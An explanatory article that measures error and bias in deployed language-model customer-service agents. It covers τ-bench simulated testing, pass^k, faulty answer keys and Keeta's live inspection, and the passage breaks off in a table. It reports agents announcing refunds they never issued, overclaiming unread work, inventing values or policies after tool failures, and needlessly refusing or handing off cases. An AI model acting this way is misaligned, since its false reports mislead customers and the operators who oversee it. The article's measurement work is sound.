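# Errors and bias in decisions by deployed language-model agents: how operators measure and reduce them

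## What counts as an error or a bias in a deployed agent

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to software tools so that it can look up records or take actions as well as converse. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, grant refunds, screen job applicants and make other decisions about people. An agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and is responsible for what it does. Agents get some of these decisions wrong, and may do so more often for some groups than for others. To measure how often an agent is wrong, its operator first has to define what counts as a wrong decision and what total to divide the number of wrong decisions by.

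Most deployed agents have less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of these deployed systems, 68% run at most 10 steps before a person intervenes. In 16 of the 20 agents covered by the interviews, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. About half of the surveyed systems serve the operator's own employees, and 40% serve outside customers. According to the study's summary, 74% of teams rely mainly on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and 52% selected model graders (language models that label another model's output as right or wrong).

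These percentages are rough. Respondents could skip any question, so the 68% rests on 60 answers and the 74% on 31. With 31 answers, chance alone leaves a margin of about 15 percentage points either way. The sample also was not random. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and events for people who build agents, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and everyone described their own system. Data collection ended in November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, which seems right. The figures are better evidence that short, supervised workflows are a normal way to run an agent.

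### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's policy allows refunds on damaged goods within 30 days of delivery and requires an employee's approval above $200. The kettle cost $48 and arrived 12 days ago, so the agent should refund it without asking an employee.

The agent reads the operator's instructions, which often include the policy, and then the customer's message. It can misread either. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes a retail agent that tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed although the order no longer had the status "delivered", which the shop's rules require. The same study warns of agents that treat a request to swap an item as a plain return. When the policy is too long to fit in the instructions, search software fetches passages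 from help pages and adds them to the model's input. The search may return an outdated page, or the model may fail to follow the correct one.

To get the order record, the agent next writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. The call can contain wrong values. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a test of customer-support agents, gives an example in which the agent enters a customer's credit score as 700 instead of 720 because 700 was the sample value in the tool's description.

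The tool may then return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced a model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to call a tool and made every result unusable. The model misled the user in 97 of 688 cases (14.1%), either by presenting a value anyway or by declining with a made-up reason, such as a policy that did not exist. Only one of those 97 responses gave a made-up reason. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed. The model never misled the user when the tool reported an error, but did so 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. In the kettle case, the agent could give a delivery date that appears in no record.

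An agent issues a refund through a tool call that changes a record, but it writes its reply to the customer separately, so it can report a refund it never made. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that announces a refund of $686 to the customer's card when the database has no record of it. Advani examined 9,876 conversations between agents and simulated customers. Of these, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of the failures the agent ended by claiming success. The share of failures that ended this way ranged from 13% for one model to 79% for another. It was close to half in airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may explain the difference, but one such domain with 15 cases is too little evidence to be sure. Agents also overstate their work outside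 customer service. In the file-review tasks of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of those runs (59% to 96%, depending on the model) ended in a misleading report.

Finally, the agent may hand the conversation to an employee. The shop's policy requires this for a $300 coffee machine, but for the kettle it wastes the employee's and the customer's time. *FAMA* (2026), which catalogues agent failures, lists a related fault in which the agent runs into a difficulty and stops without trying an alternative.

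Five kinds of error cover most of what can happen along this path:

| Kind of error | Definition | In the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The agent tells the customer something untrue, or something that its documents and records do not support | It gives the refund period as 14 days |
| Misapplied policy | The agent decides against a rule that it had available | It counts the 30 days from the order date and refuses |
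| Wrong action | The agent changes a record in a way that neither the request nor the policy calls for | It refunds the whole order |
| Action reported but not performed | The reply announces an action that the records do not show | It confirms a refund and issues none |
| Needless refusal or handover | The agent declines or passes on a case that it should have settled | It sends the $48 refund for approval |

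One conversation can contain several of these errors, and a correct final result can hide them. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) compared what agents said with the records they had read, the policy they had received and the actions they had taken. In tests with simulated retail customers, GPT-5 brought the database to the right final state in 79% of attempts. The figure fell to 58% when the agent also had to follow procedure, make faithful statements and respect the customer's wishes. For Mistral Large 3, it fell from 68% to 16%. A model grader found the violations, and people who rechecked a sample of 150 agreed with it 89% of the time, so the drop is too large to be mostly grader error. However, the stricter score treats a misquoted rule as seriously as a forbidden refund, which few operators would do.

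### A false statement and its cost: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

An agent can cost its operator money just by giving a wrong answer, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The bot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, which allowed no reduced fare after travel. Moffatt booked flights, applied within a week, and did not get the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the bot had used "misleading words".

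Air Canada argued before the tribunal, without giving reasons, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to know which part of a website is accurate and should not have to check one part against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never filed them.

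Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish that it was a language model. The standard was reasonable care rather than perfection, so the decision also leaves open whether evidence of careful testing would have changed the outcome.

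### Rates and their units

Moffatt received one false claim, in one answer, in one conversation. Over many conversations these three counts drift apart. Take 1,000 conversations with 4 answers each and 5 factual claims per answer, which makes 4,000 answers and 20,000 claims, and suppose that 40 of the claims are false. The rate per claim is 40 ÷ 20,000, or 0.2%. The other two rates depend on how the false claims cluster:

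| How the 40 false claims fall | Answers with an error | Conversations with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Each in a different conversation | 40 (1%) | 40 (4%) |
| At random, each claim independent | about 40 (1.0%) | about 39 (3.9%) |
| Two per affected answer, two such answers per affected conversation | 20 (0.5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Packed as tightly as possible | 8 (0.2%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The random case follows from the chance that a group of claims contains at least one false one: 1 − 0.998⁵ for an answer and 1 − 0.998²⁰ for a conversation. For any pattern,

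rate per conversation = rate per claim × claims per conversation ÷ average number of false claims in an affected conversation.

In the third row, this gives 0.2% × 20 ÷ 4 = 1%. The same agent can therefore have an error rate of 0.2% or 4%, and neither figure is misleading if the operator reports its unit.

Errors in real conversations cluster. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) checked 400 conversations of two answers each and found errors in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). If errors were independent, about 53% of conversations would have contained at least one, and about 39 conversations would have had errors in both answers. In fact, 163 conversations (40.8%) contained at least one error, and 88 had errors in both answers. The conversations date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the pattern is still instructive.

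Longer answers can make the error rate per answer much higher than the rate per claim. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that answer legal questions from retrieved texts. Their best system on European data-protection law made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models from 2024 and 2025, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained a major wrong claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

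An error rate also depends on which cases its denominator leaves out. Advani's 616 false announcements are 36% of failed conversations and 6% of all conversations. Leaving out refusals can also change how models compare. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini answered 75% of short factual questions wrongly and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and declined 52%. Per question asked, gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors. Per question answered, its error rate was 54% against 76%, a much smaller advantage. An operator worried about misinformed customers will want the rate per question asked, while the rate per question answered shows how far to trust an answer once given. Refund errors are most naturally measured by action and by sum of money.

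### Bias

Bias is a systematic difference between groups in the decisions an agent makes or in the quality of its answers, rather than a difference that chance would produce in a small sample. An operator can learn almost nothing about bias from an overall error rate. For example, a shop might owe refunds to 1,000 customers, of whom 800 are native speakers of its language and 200 are not. One agent wrongly refuses 8 of the native speakers (1%) and 22 of the others (11%). It is right 97% of the time, but non-native speakers are eleven times as likely to be denied money they are owed. A second agent that wrongly refuses 20% of each group makes far more errors but is unbiased on this measure.

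An agent can have the same error rate for two groups and still treat them differently. For example, it might err on 5% of cases in each group, but grant undeserved refunds to one and deny deserved refunds to the other. The comparison therefore has to separate undeserved approvals from undeserved denials within each group. For selection decisions such as hiring, a common summary is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

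Differences in answer quality are harder to interpret. Das and colleagues found that answers to questions written for legal experts generally contained fewer false claims than answers to questions written for citizens or civil officers. That could mean laypeople get worse service, but the groups' questions also differed, and some may have been harder.

An agent can be biased without making any of the five kinds of error above. Cao and colleagues mention the risk that agents demand extra verification from some groups of users, though they did not measure it. Bias can also arise when the agent has discretion. If the shop's policy lets the agent add a $10 voucher as an apology, it can correctly give or withhold one. But if native speakers got the voucher twice as often as non-native speakers for the same complaint, a reviewer reading the conversations one at a time would find nothing wrong,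 and only the totals for each group would reveal the difference.

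## Testing an agent on simulated customers before release

Before releasing an agent, an operator can have a second language model play the customer and count how often the agent gets the case wrong. The best-known tests of this kind are the τ-bench (tau-bench) family from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The first version, released in June 2024, simulated an online shop and an airline. A 2025 version added technical support for a telecom company, and *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added a bank and spoken conversations.

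### How a test conversation runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design. The fictional shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach the database only through 15 tools, 7 of which change records. It also receives a policy document. The tools block some breaches of the policy, such as charging a card that is not on the customer's account. The agent has to apply other rules itself. The airline's agent, for example, has to work out how many bags a passenger must pay for.

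Each task gives the customer model a scenario that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Under the shop's policy, a return changes the order's status to "return requested", and only items from orders marked "delivered" can be exchanged, so the agent cannot do both. The return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should file the return.

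The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Software sets the database to its starting state and gives the agent the policy and the tools.
2. The customer model makes its request in its own words. It sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls.
3. The agent replies, asks questions and calls tools until the customer model sends a stop signal.
4. Software compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced.
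5. Software also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

The agent passes only if it passes both checks. Its phrasing and the number of records it looks up don't affect the result. The customer model words its messages differently on each run, so testers can get new conversations by repeating the same task.

### Checking the records instead of the reply

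In the kettle case, the correct final database contains one refund of $48. If the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way but never calls the refund tool, the database doesn't change and the agent fails the test, though someone reading only the conversation would see nothing wrong. Comparing the final database with the correct one also catches a refund of the whole order or a refund to the wrong card. Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article from Salesforce's engineering team, points out that an agent given the same instructions twice may make the tool call in one run and only report making it in the other.

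An agent can pass the test and still have made mistakes. Yao and colleagues note that it might break the policy by filing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, which leaves the same records. The method can also miss errors when the right outcome is to change nothing. If the kettle had arrived 60 days ago, the agent should refuse the refund, so the expected database would be identical to the starting one. An agent that announced a refund but issued none would still match it. The search of the agent's messages would not catch the false announcement, because it checks only for required facts. Cao and colleagues' stricter scoring also checks the agent's statements, so it catches some false claims like this.

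According to Banerjee, Salesforce's test, CRMAgentBench, also checks which tools the agent called, in what order and with what values, and whether the agent did anything forbidden or changed an unrelated record. The agent fails a task if it fails any one check. The strongest model passed 96% of the easy tasks but 66% of the hard ones. In some of the hard tasks, the agent has to look up an identifier that it isn't given.

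Scoring by final records also affects what researchers can learn from τ-bench. In *SABER*, an Amazon study, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared failed and successful runs. Each extra or missing action that changes a record cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 1% to 19%. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, since a lookup cannot change the database records used to score the run.

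### Repeated attempts: pass^k

An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If testers run each task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

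where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 attempts and k = 4, it is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. It would be simpler to raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.75⁴ = 32%, but that method overestimates on average, because a lucky series of attempts raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it.

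The pass@k metric is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks, where a developer can run the attempts and discard the ones that fail. A customer gets only one decision about a refund, so pass@k would overstate the reliability of a customer-service agent.

Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest:

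| k | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% |
| 8 | 0.9⁸ = 43% | (1 + 0.8⁸) ÷ 2 = 58% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% |

If customers bring these tasks equally often, both agents make the same number of errors. But B's errors all fall in half of the tasks, so its operator could send those tasks to employees, an option A's operator doesn't have. Agent A's pass^k falls towards zero as k grows, while B's never drops below 50%. Testers have begun to use large values of k. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, described in Kundu (2026), *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, tests whether an agent can succeed twenty times in a row.

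In the original retail test, GPT-4o passed about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of passing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. Yao and colleagues correctly took the drop as a sign of inconsistency. An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have had a pass^8 of only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### Results in the four domains

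Models now pass most tasks in the three older domains. In the table below, the retail and airline scores and the first telecom score come from a submission to Sierra's leaderboard, as recorded in LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, a collection of published results. The other telecom score comes from the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers. The two earlier banking scores come from Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, and the newest comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

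| Domain | Tasks passed on one attempt | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 84.4% | Qwen3.5-397B | March 2026 |
| Airline | 81.5% | Qwen3.5-397B | March 2026 |
| Telecom | 97.8% | Qwen3.5-397B | March 2026 |
| Telecom | 99.1% | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | undated |
| Banking | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 | March 2026 |
| Banking | 37.4% | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 |
| Banking | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max | autumn 2026 |

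LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* reports a higher retail score, 91.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the site has verified none of the 23 scores it lists.

The banking test is harder mainly because the agent's policy is now spread over 698 documents instead of contained in one short one. An average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls. The agent also has to find many of its tools in the documents before it can use them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's notes on its own version of the test. Search is only part of the difficulty, because even when Sierra gave agents exactly the documents they needed, the best success rate was about 40%.

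Sierra read thousands of these conversations and found that the better agents searched again when the customer raised something new, and searched more precisely. GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Many weaker agents carried out the right actions but added one that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a replacement card. The extra action fails the test, and a real customer might not want it. GPT-5.5 was also more reliable, with a pass^4 of 20.6%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.2.

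Better models may not explain all of the rise from 37.4% to 51.3%, since Sierra and Artificial Analysis ran the test separately and may have set up the document search differently. The banking results may also leave out the best models of autumn 2026, because Artificial Analysis replaced the test in its main index that September. The replacement, AutomationBench-AA, is a set of 657 simulated business tasks, kept private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of those tasks.

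Developers can tune an agent to public test tasks by accident. In December 2025, Princeton University's HAL project removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

### Faulty answer keys

This kind of test is reliable only if its expected databases are correct, and many of the original ones were wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have faulty grading or a faulty specification. Some answer keys name the wrong passengers or require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. Other tasks are ambiguous, or are set in the past, which makes the requested action impossible.

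Cuadron and colleagues checked every airline and retail task by hand. In one airline task, the expected outcome included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows such a certificate only if the passenger changes or cancels the booking, which this passenger did not want to do, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. In one retail task, the expected outcome was an exchange of an item for an identical one, which the shop forbids. The customer's instructions also lacked necessary detail in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, only one of which counted as correct.

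Yao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by running each retail task more than 40 times with an early agent and re-examining the tasks it rarely solved. This check can expose a task that nobody can pass, but it is less likely to expose one where the agent's solution and the answer key contain the same mistake.

Such faults lower the highest score an agent can reach, and they can also put agents in the wrong order. Let f be the share of faulty tasks, a the agent's success rate on sound tasks, and m the share of faulty tasks on which it happens to match the key. Then

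score = (1 − f) × a + f × m.

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30% of tasks. An agent that succeeds on 95% of the other tasks and never matches a wrong key scores 66.5%. A worse agent that succeeds on only 85% of the other tasks, but matches the wrong key on 40% of the faulty ones, scores 71.5%.

Something like this seems to have happened in the airline test. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. They corrected the keys, filled in the customers' instructions and ran three models on both versions:

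| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 took the lead by less than a percentage point, too small a difference to be meaningful.

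Princeton's researchers deleted the 24 faulty tasks instead of repairing them. HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a best score of 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks, compared with 58.8% on all 50. The average over the 13 agents on each list rises from 44% to 62%. If both lists cover the same agents, as seems likely, the agents passed about a quarter of the faulty tasks on average, either by guessing the intent of an ambiguous task or by making the same error as the answer key. The deletion may also have removed some tasks that were simply hard, so the higher scores could partly reflect an easier test.

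Ambiguous tasks distort pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, even more than they distort the average success rate. If a task doesn't specify which of two credit cards to use and the answer key accepts only one, even a perfectly dependable agent has to guess. It would succeed about half the time, and its pass^8 on that task would be about 0.4%, which would make it look erratic.

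Sierra adopted many of the Amazon team's corrections in March 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. Qwen3.5-397B's airline score of 81.5% is above the 70% limit, which suggests that its testers already used corrected tasks or that the limit was a rough estimate.

### Rephrased requests and failing tools

Even with a correct answer key, a standard τ-bench run has fewer disruptions than live service, where customers phrase requests oddly and databases time out. Princeton's project therefore scores its 13 agents on several aspects of reliability as well as accuracy, each from 0 to 1. Consistency is how far repeated runs of a task agree, and robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or testers reword the instructions. The project also measures whether an agent's confidence predicts its success and how often it breaks rules.

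On the 26 sound airline tasks, these measures show differences between agents with similar accuracy. Princeton HAL reports that the most accurate agent (83.1%) scored 0.77 for consistent outcomes, while one with 78.5% accuracy scored 0.50. Consistency should be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that passed only 32.1% of its runs still scored 0.69, mostly by failing the same tasks repeatedly. Rewording lowered performance more than tool failures did for most agents, with scores from 0.74 to 1.00. Compliance with the rules ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 and was generally higher for the more accurate agents. Small differences between agents are weak evidence because there were only 26 tasks.

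*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents with both reworded requests and tool failures. It has 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and measures success by the final records. Light rewording swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the customer's conditions. Stronger rewording adds irrelevant details, mid-conversation corrections and full paraphrases. In 800 of the 1,280 runs, software also made about 15% to 20% of tool calls time out, hit a usage limit or return damaged data. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, in two agent designs.

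Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) with the stronger rewording. The direction is believable, but the runs cover only 20 tasks, with two attempts per setting, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gupta also reports that usage limits were the most harmful type of failure, by 2.5 percentage points, or two of the 80 runs for each type. Gupta writes in the paper's introduction that single-attempt scores overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, which is well above the 7.5% to 10% drops measured under tool failures.

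Which failures an operator tests probably matters more than how many. The model that Sethi and colleagues tested coped with explicit error messages but often misled users when a tool reported success without returning a usable value. An operator that tests only with timeouts could therefore miss the worse problem.

### Tasks from companies' own requirements

A shop or an HR department may have work that is very different from τ-bench tasks. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, built a test from 94 tasks that seven companies gave their agents. They asked each company what it needed, turned the answers into tasks that software can run and score, and revised them with the company's experts. They kept the vague instructions and mixed file types of the originals. Most of the tasks require agents to produce professional documents and analyses, so the test complements simulated conversations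 rather than replacing them.

Lu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of a model and the product it runs in. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100, but the same model scored 53.45 in Codex. An operator that picks a model from a leaderboard and builds its own software around it could therefore get a quite different result. Scores also varied by type of work, from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources, the field closest to screening job applicants. These scores are averages from several grading methods, including model graders, so a score of 64 does not mean that the agent completed 64% of the tasks.

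Few companies seem to test their products this carefully. Of 27 AI product companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, 63% had little confidence that a new model version improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging new versions. At 70% of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

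## Finding errors in live conversations

When an agent serves real customers, nobody has worked out in advance what the correct final records would be, so software cannot score the agent as it does in a simulated test. Instead, a person or a model grader has to read the log of messages, tool calls and their results and decide whether the agent was wrong. Careful reading is slow, so a busy operator can examine only some of its conversations. How the operator chooses them determines whether it can estimate an error rate or only list the errors it found.

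### Choosing which conversations to examine

Suppose the online shop has 100,000 conversations in a month and its agent gets 2,000 of them wrong, a live error rate of 2%. The shop doesn't know this figure. Its reviewers, who in this example never make mistakes, have time to read 1,000 conversations. They could draw these at random, so that every conversation has the same chance of selection. They could also let software rank the conversations by how suspicious they look and start at the top, or read the 500 conversations that customers flagged as wrong. The results might look like this:

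| Conversations examined | Errors found | What the shop can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 20 | About 2% of all conversations are wrong (95% interval: 1.3% to 3.1%) |
| The 1,000 most suspicious | 400 | At least 0.4% are wrong |
| 500 flagged by customers | 300 | At least 0.3% are wrong |

Only the random sample gives an estimate of the error rate. Errors appear in 40% of the suspicious conversations and 60% of the flagged ones, but those shares mostly reflect how well the software ranks conversations and what customers choose to report. Dividing the errors found by all 100,000 conversations gives only a minimum rate, because it leaves out any errors in the conversations the shop didn't read.

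Random samples are a slow way to find errors, though, and nearly useless for rare ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns will break the company's harassment rules. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 random turns would have about an 8% chance of seeing a violation. Finding none would rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%, 35 times the forecast.

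A random sample also represents only the conversations it was drawn from. For that forecast, OpenAI sampled uniformly from text-only conversations with ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve models. If the shop did the same, its sample would leave out conversations in which customers send a photo of the cracked kettle.

### How Keeta inspects its agent's conversations

An operator can also combine these methods. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe the inspection system at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta's agent handles complaints about missing items, cold food, late deliveries and refunds in seven markets, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. The inspection runs around the clock. A frontier model from outside the company does the judging, so the agent's own model never grades its own conversations. The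 procedure has seven steps:

1. **Freezing.** The system fixes the set of finished conversations to inspect and the evidence on each one: the dialogue, the tool calls and results, the state of the order and the policy that applied.
2. **Hiding labels.** It withholds quality scores from other systems, experiment labels and the name of the model that handled the conversation. A grader that knew another system had already failed a conversation could simply repeat that verdict.
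3. **Screening.** A screening model gives each conversation a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It also records whether an error is visible, how many places in the log point to it and how far the verdict depends on evidence that the log lacks.
4. **Admission.** The system can analyse only a limited number of conversations in depth, and it fills those places from three groups: high scores backed by strong evidence, scores close to the screening threshold, and low-scoring or rare types of conversation.
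5. **Deep analysis.** For each admitted conversation, the grader establishes what the customer wanted, which procedure the system chose, what the agent did or promised, whether that broke a rule, and whether the evidence is sufficient. If it finds an error, it also suggests a cause and a fix. Each conclusion has to cite a place in the log.
6. **Independent review.** A separate reviewer challenges the analysis against the policy. If evidence is missing or conclusions conflict, the analysis goes back for revision.
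7. **End state.** Each admitted conversation ends as bad, expected, inconclusive or failed. "Expected" means that the agent behaved as it should have, and "failed" that the review itself broke down.

A conversation counts as bad only if the reviewer finds an error and the case file passes a final check for complete evidence and a single identifiable faulty turn. The system records unclear cases as inconclusive or sends them to a person.

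The mixture of groups in step 4 matters because the screening model learns from the results. Confirmed errors become examples of what to look for, and conversations judged "expected" become examples of what to ignore. If Keeta selected only the highest-scoring conversations, the model would keep finding the kinds of error it already detects. Scores near the threshold show where its classifications are uncertain, and the low-scoring group may reveal new kinds of error. Low customer ratings, long conversations and repeated requests for a human can raise a score but can't qualify a conversation for the high-score group on their own.

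Jiang and colleagues follow two refund enquiries from Saudi Arabia, both from 1 August 2026, through the procedure. In one, a customer had paid for an order but received no confirmation, and named the merchant. The agent looked up an order from a different merchant, delivered three days earlier, and reported that this order had no refund request. The customer corrected the agent, which acknowledged the correction, but the conversation then displayed the wrong order again and the customer clicked to confirm it. The agent passed the case to an employee without ever checking the right order. The reviewer confirmed this as an error at the first attempt. The lookup tool had also kept returning the wrong order, so the model may not have been the only cause.

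The other conversation also looked suspicious, because the customer had been waiting over an hour for a refund, the agent never said where the refund stood, and the order suggested on screen was from the wrong merchant. But the lookup tool had returned no order, and Keeta's policy then allows the agent only to ask the customer to pick one. The first review rejected the analysis, and after a revision the second review classed the agent's behaviour as expected. A reviewer who went by the customer's mood would probably have counted an error. It took 26 minutes to reach the verdict on a logged exchange that lasted 45 seconds.

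Separating the analyst from the reviewer is a sensible precaution, but if the same outside model does both jobs, the reviewer may share the analyst's blind spots and so approve some of its mistakes.

### The confirmed-bad rate

Keeta's main measure is the confirmed-bad rate:

confirmed-bad rate = conversations confirmed as bad ÷ all conversations in the frozen set.

The denominator includes the conversations that nobody analysed in depth and those that ended without a verdict. Take a frozen set of 10,000 conversations with these invented results:

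| Outcome | Conversations | Actual errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 120 | 120 |
| Expected | 340 | 0 |
| Inconclusive or failed | 40 | 15 |
| Never admitted | 9,500 | 95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 230 |

The confirmed-bad rate is 120 ÷ 10,000, or 1.2%, while the true error rate is 2.3%. As long as every confirmed error is real, the confirmed-bad rate can't exceed the true rate, because confirmed errors are a subset of all errors and both rates have the same denominator. If the operator divided by the 500 admitted conversations instead, it would get 24%, which is far too high because the system admitted many of them for looking suspicious.

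If the operator counted every conversation as wrong unless the reviewer had cleared it, the error rate would be 96.6%, which is too high to be a useful upper bound.

The confirmed-bad rate also equals the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the inspection confirms, here 2.3% × 120 ÷ 230 = 1.2%, so it can change while the agent stays the same. If the operator doubled its reviewing capacity and confirmed 160 errors instead of 120, the rate would rise to 1.6%. If the screening model got worse, the rate would fall and the agent would seem to have improved. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues use the live figure only to monitor the service. They compare versions of their model on a fixed set of 559 simulated conversations, and the confirmed-bad rates they publish come from that set, not from live conversations.

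The lower bound holds only if false confirmations do not outnumber missed errors. In the example above, where the inspection missed 110 errors, only an extraordinarily bad reviewer would make that many false confirmations. But false confirmations could easily outnumber missed errors in a small set where the system examines nearly everything and misses almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues call the rate "conservative", which is plausible but unproven, because they have not yet reported how the inspection's verdicts compare with those of human annotators in the languages Keeta serves. An operator that knows how often its grader errs can correct the rate for those mistakes.

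An operator could turn the bound into an estimate by adding a random sample of the conversations that it never admitted. Suppose it examines 200 of the 9,500 and finds 2 errors. The 95% interval for that group runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, or roughly 11 to 340 errors. Adding the 120 confirmed errors, and leaving aside the 40 cases without a verdict, gives an overall rate between 1.3% and 4.6%. A larger sample would narrow this wide range. Keeta's low-scoring group is meant to find new kinds of error and favours rare types of conversation, so it could replace the random sample only if Keeta recorded each conversation's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly.

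### Factual errors on ChatGPT traffic

The best-known public figures on errors in ordinary use concern ChatGPT, a general assistant with a far wider range of topics than a shop's agent. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A model grader with web access then picked out the factual claims in each response and marked major and minor errors. OpenAI reported these results for models that could browse the web:

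| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
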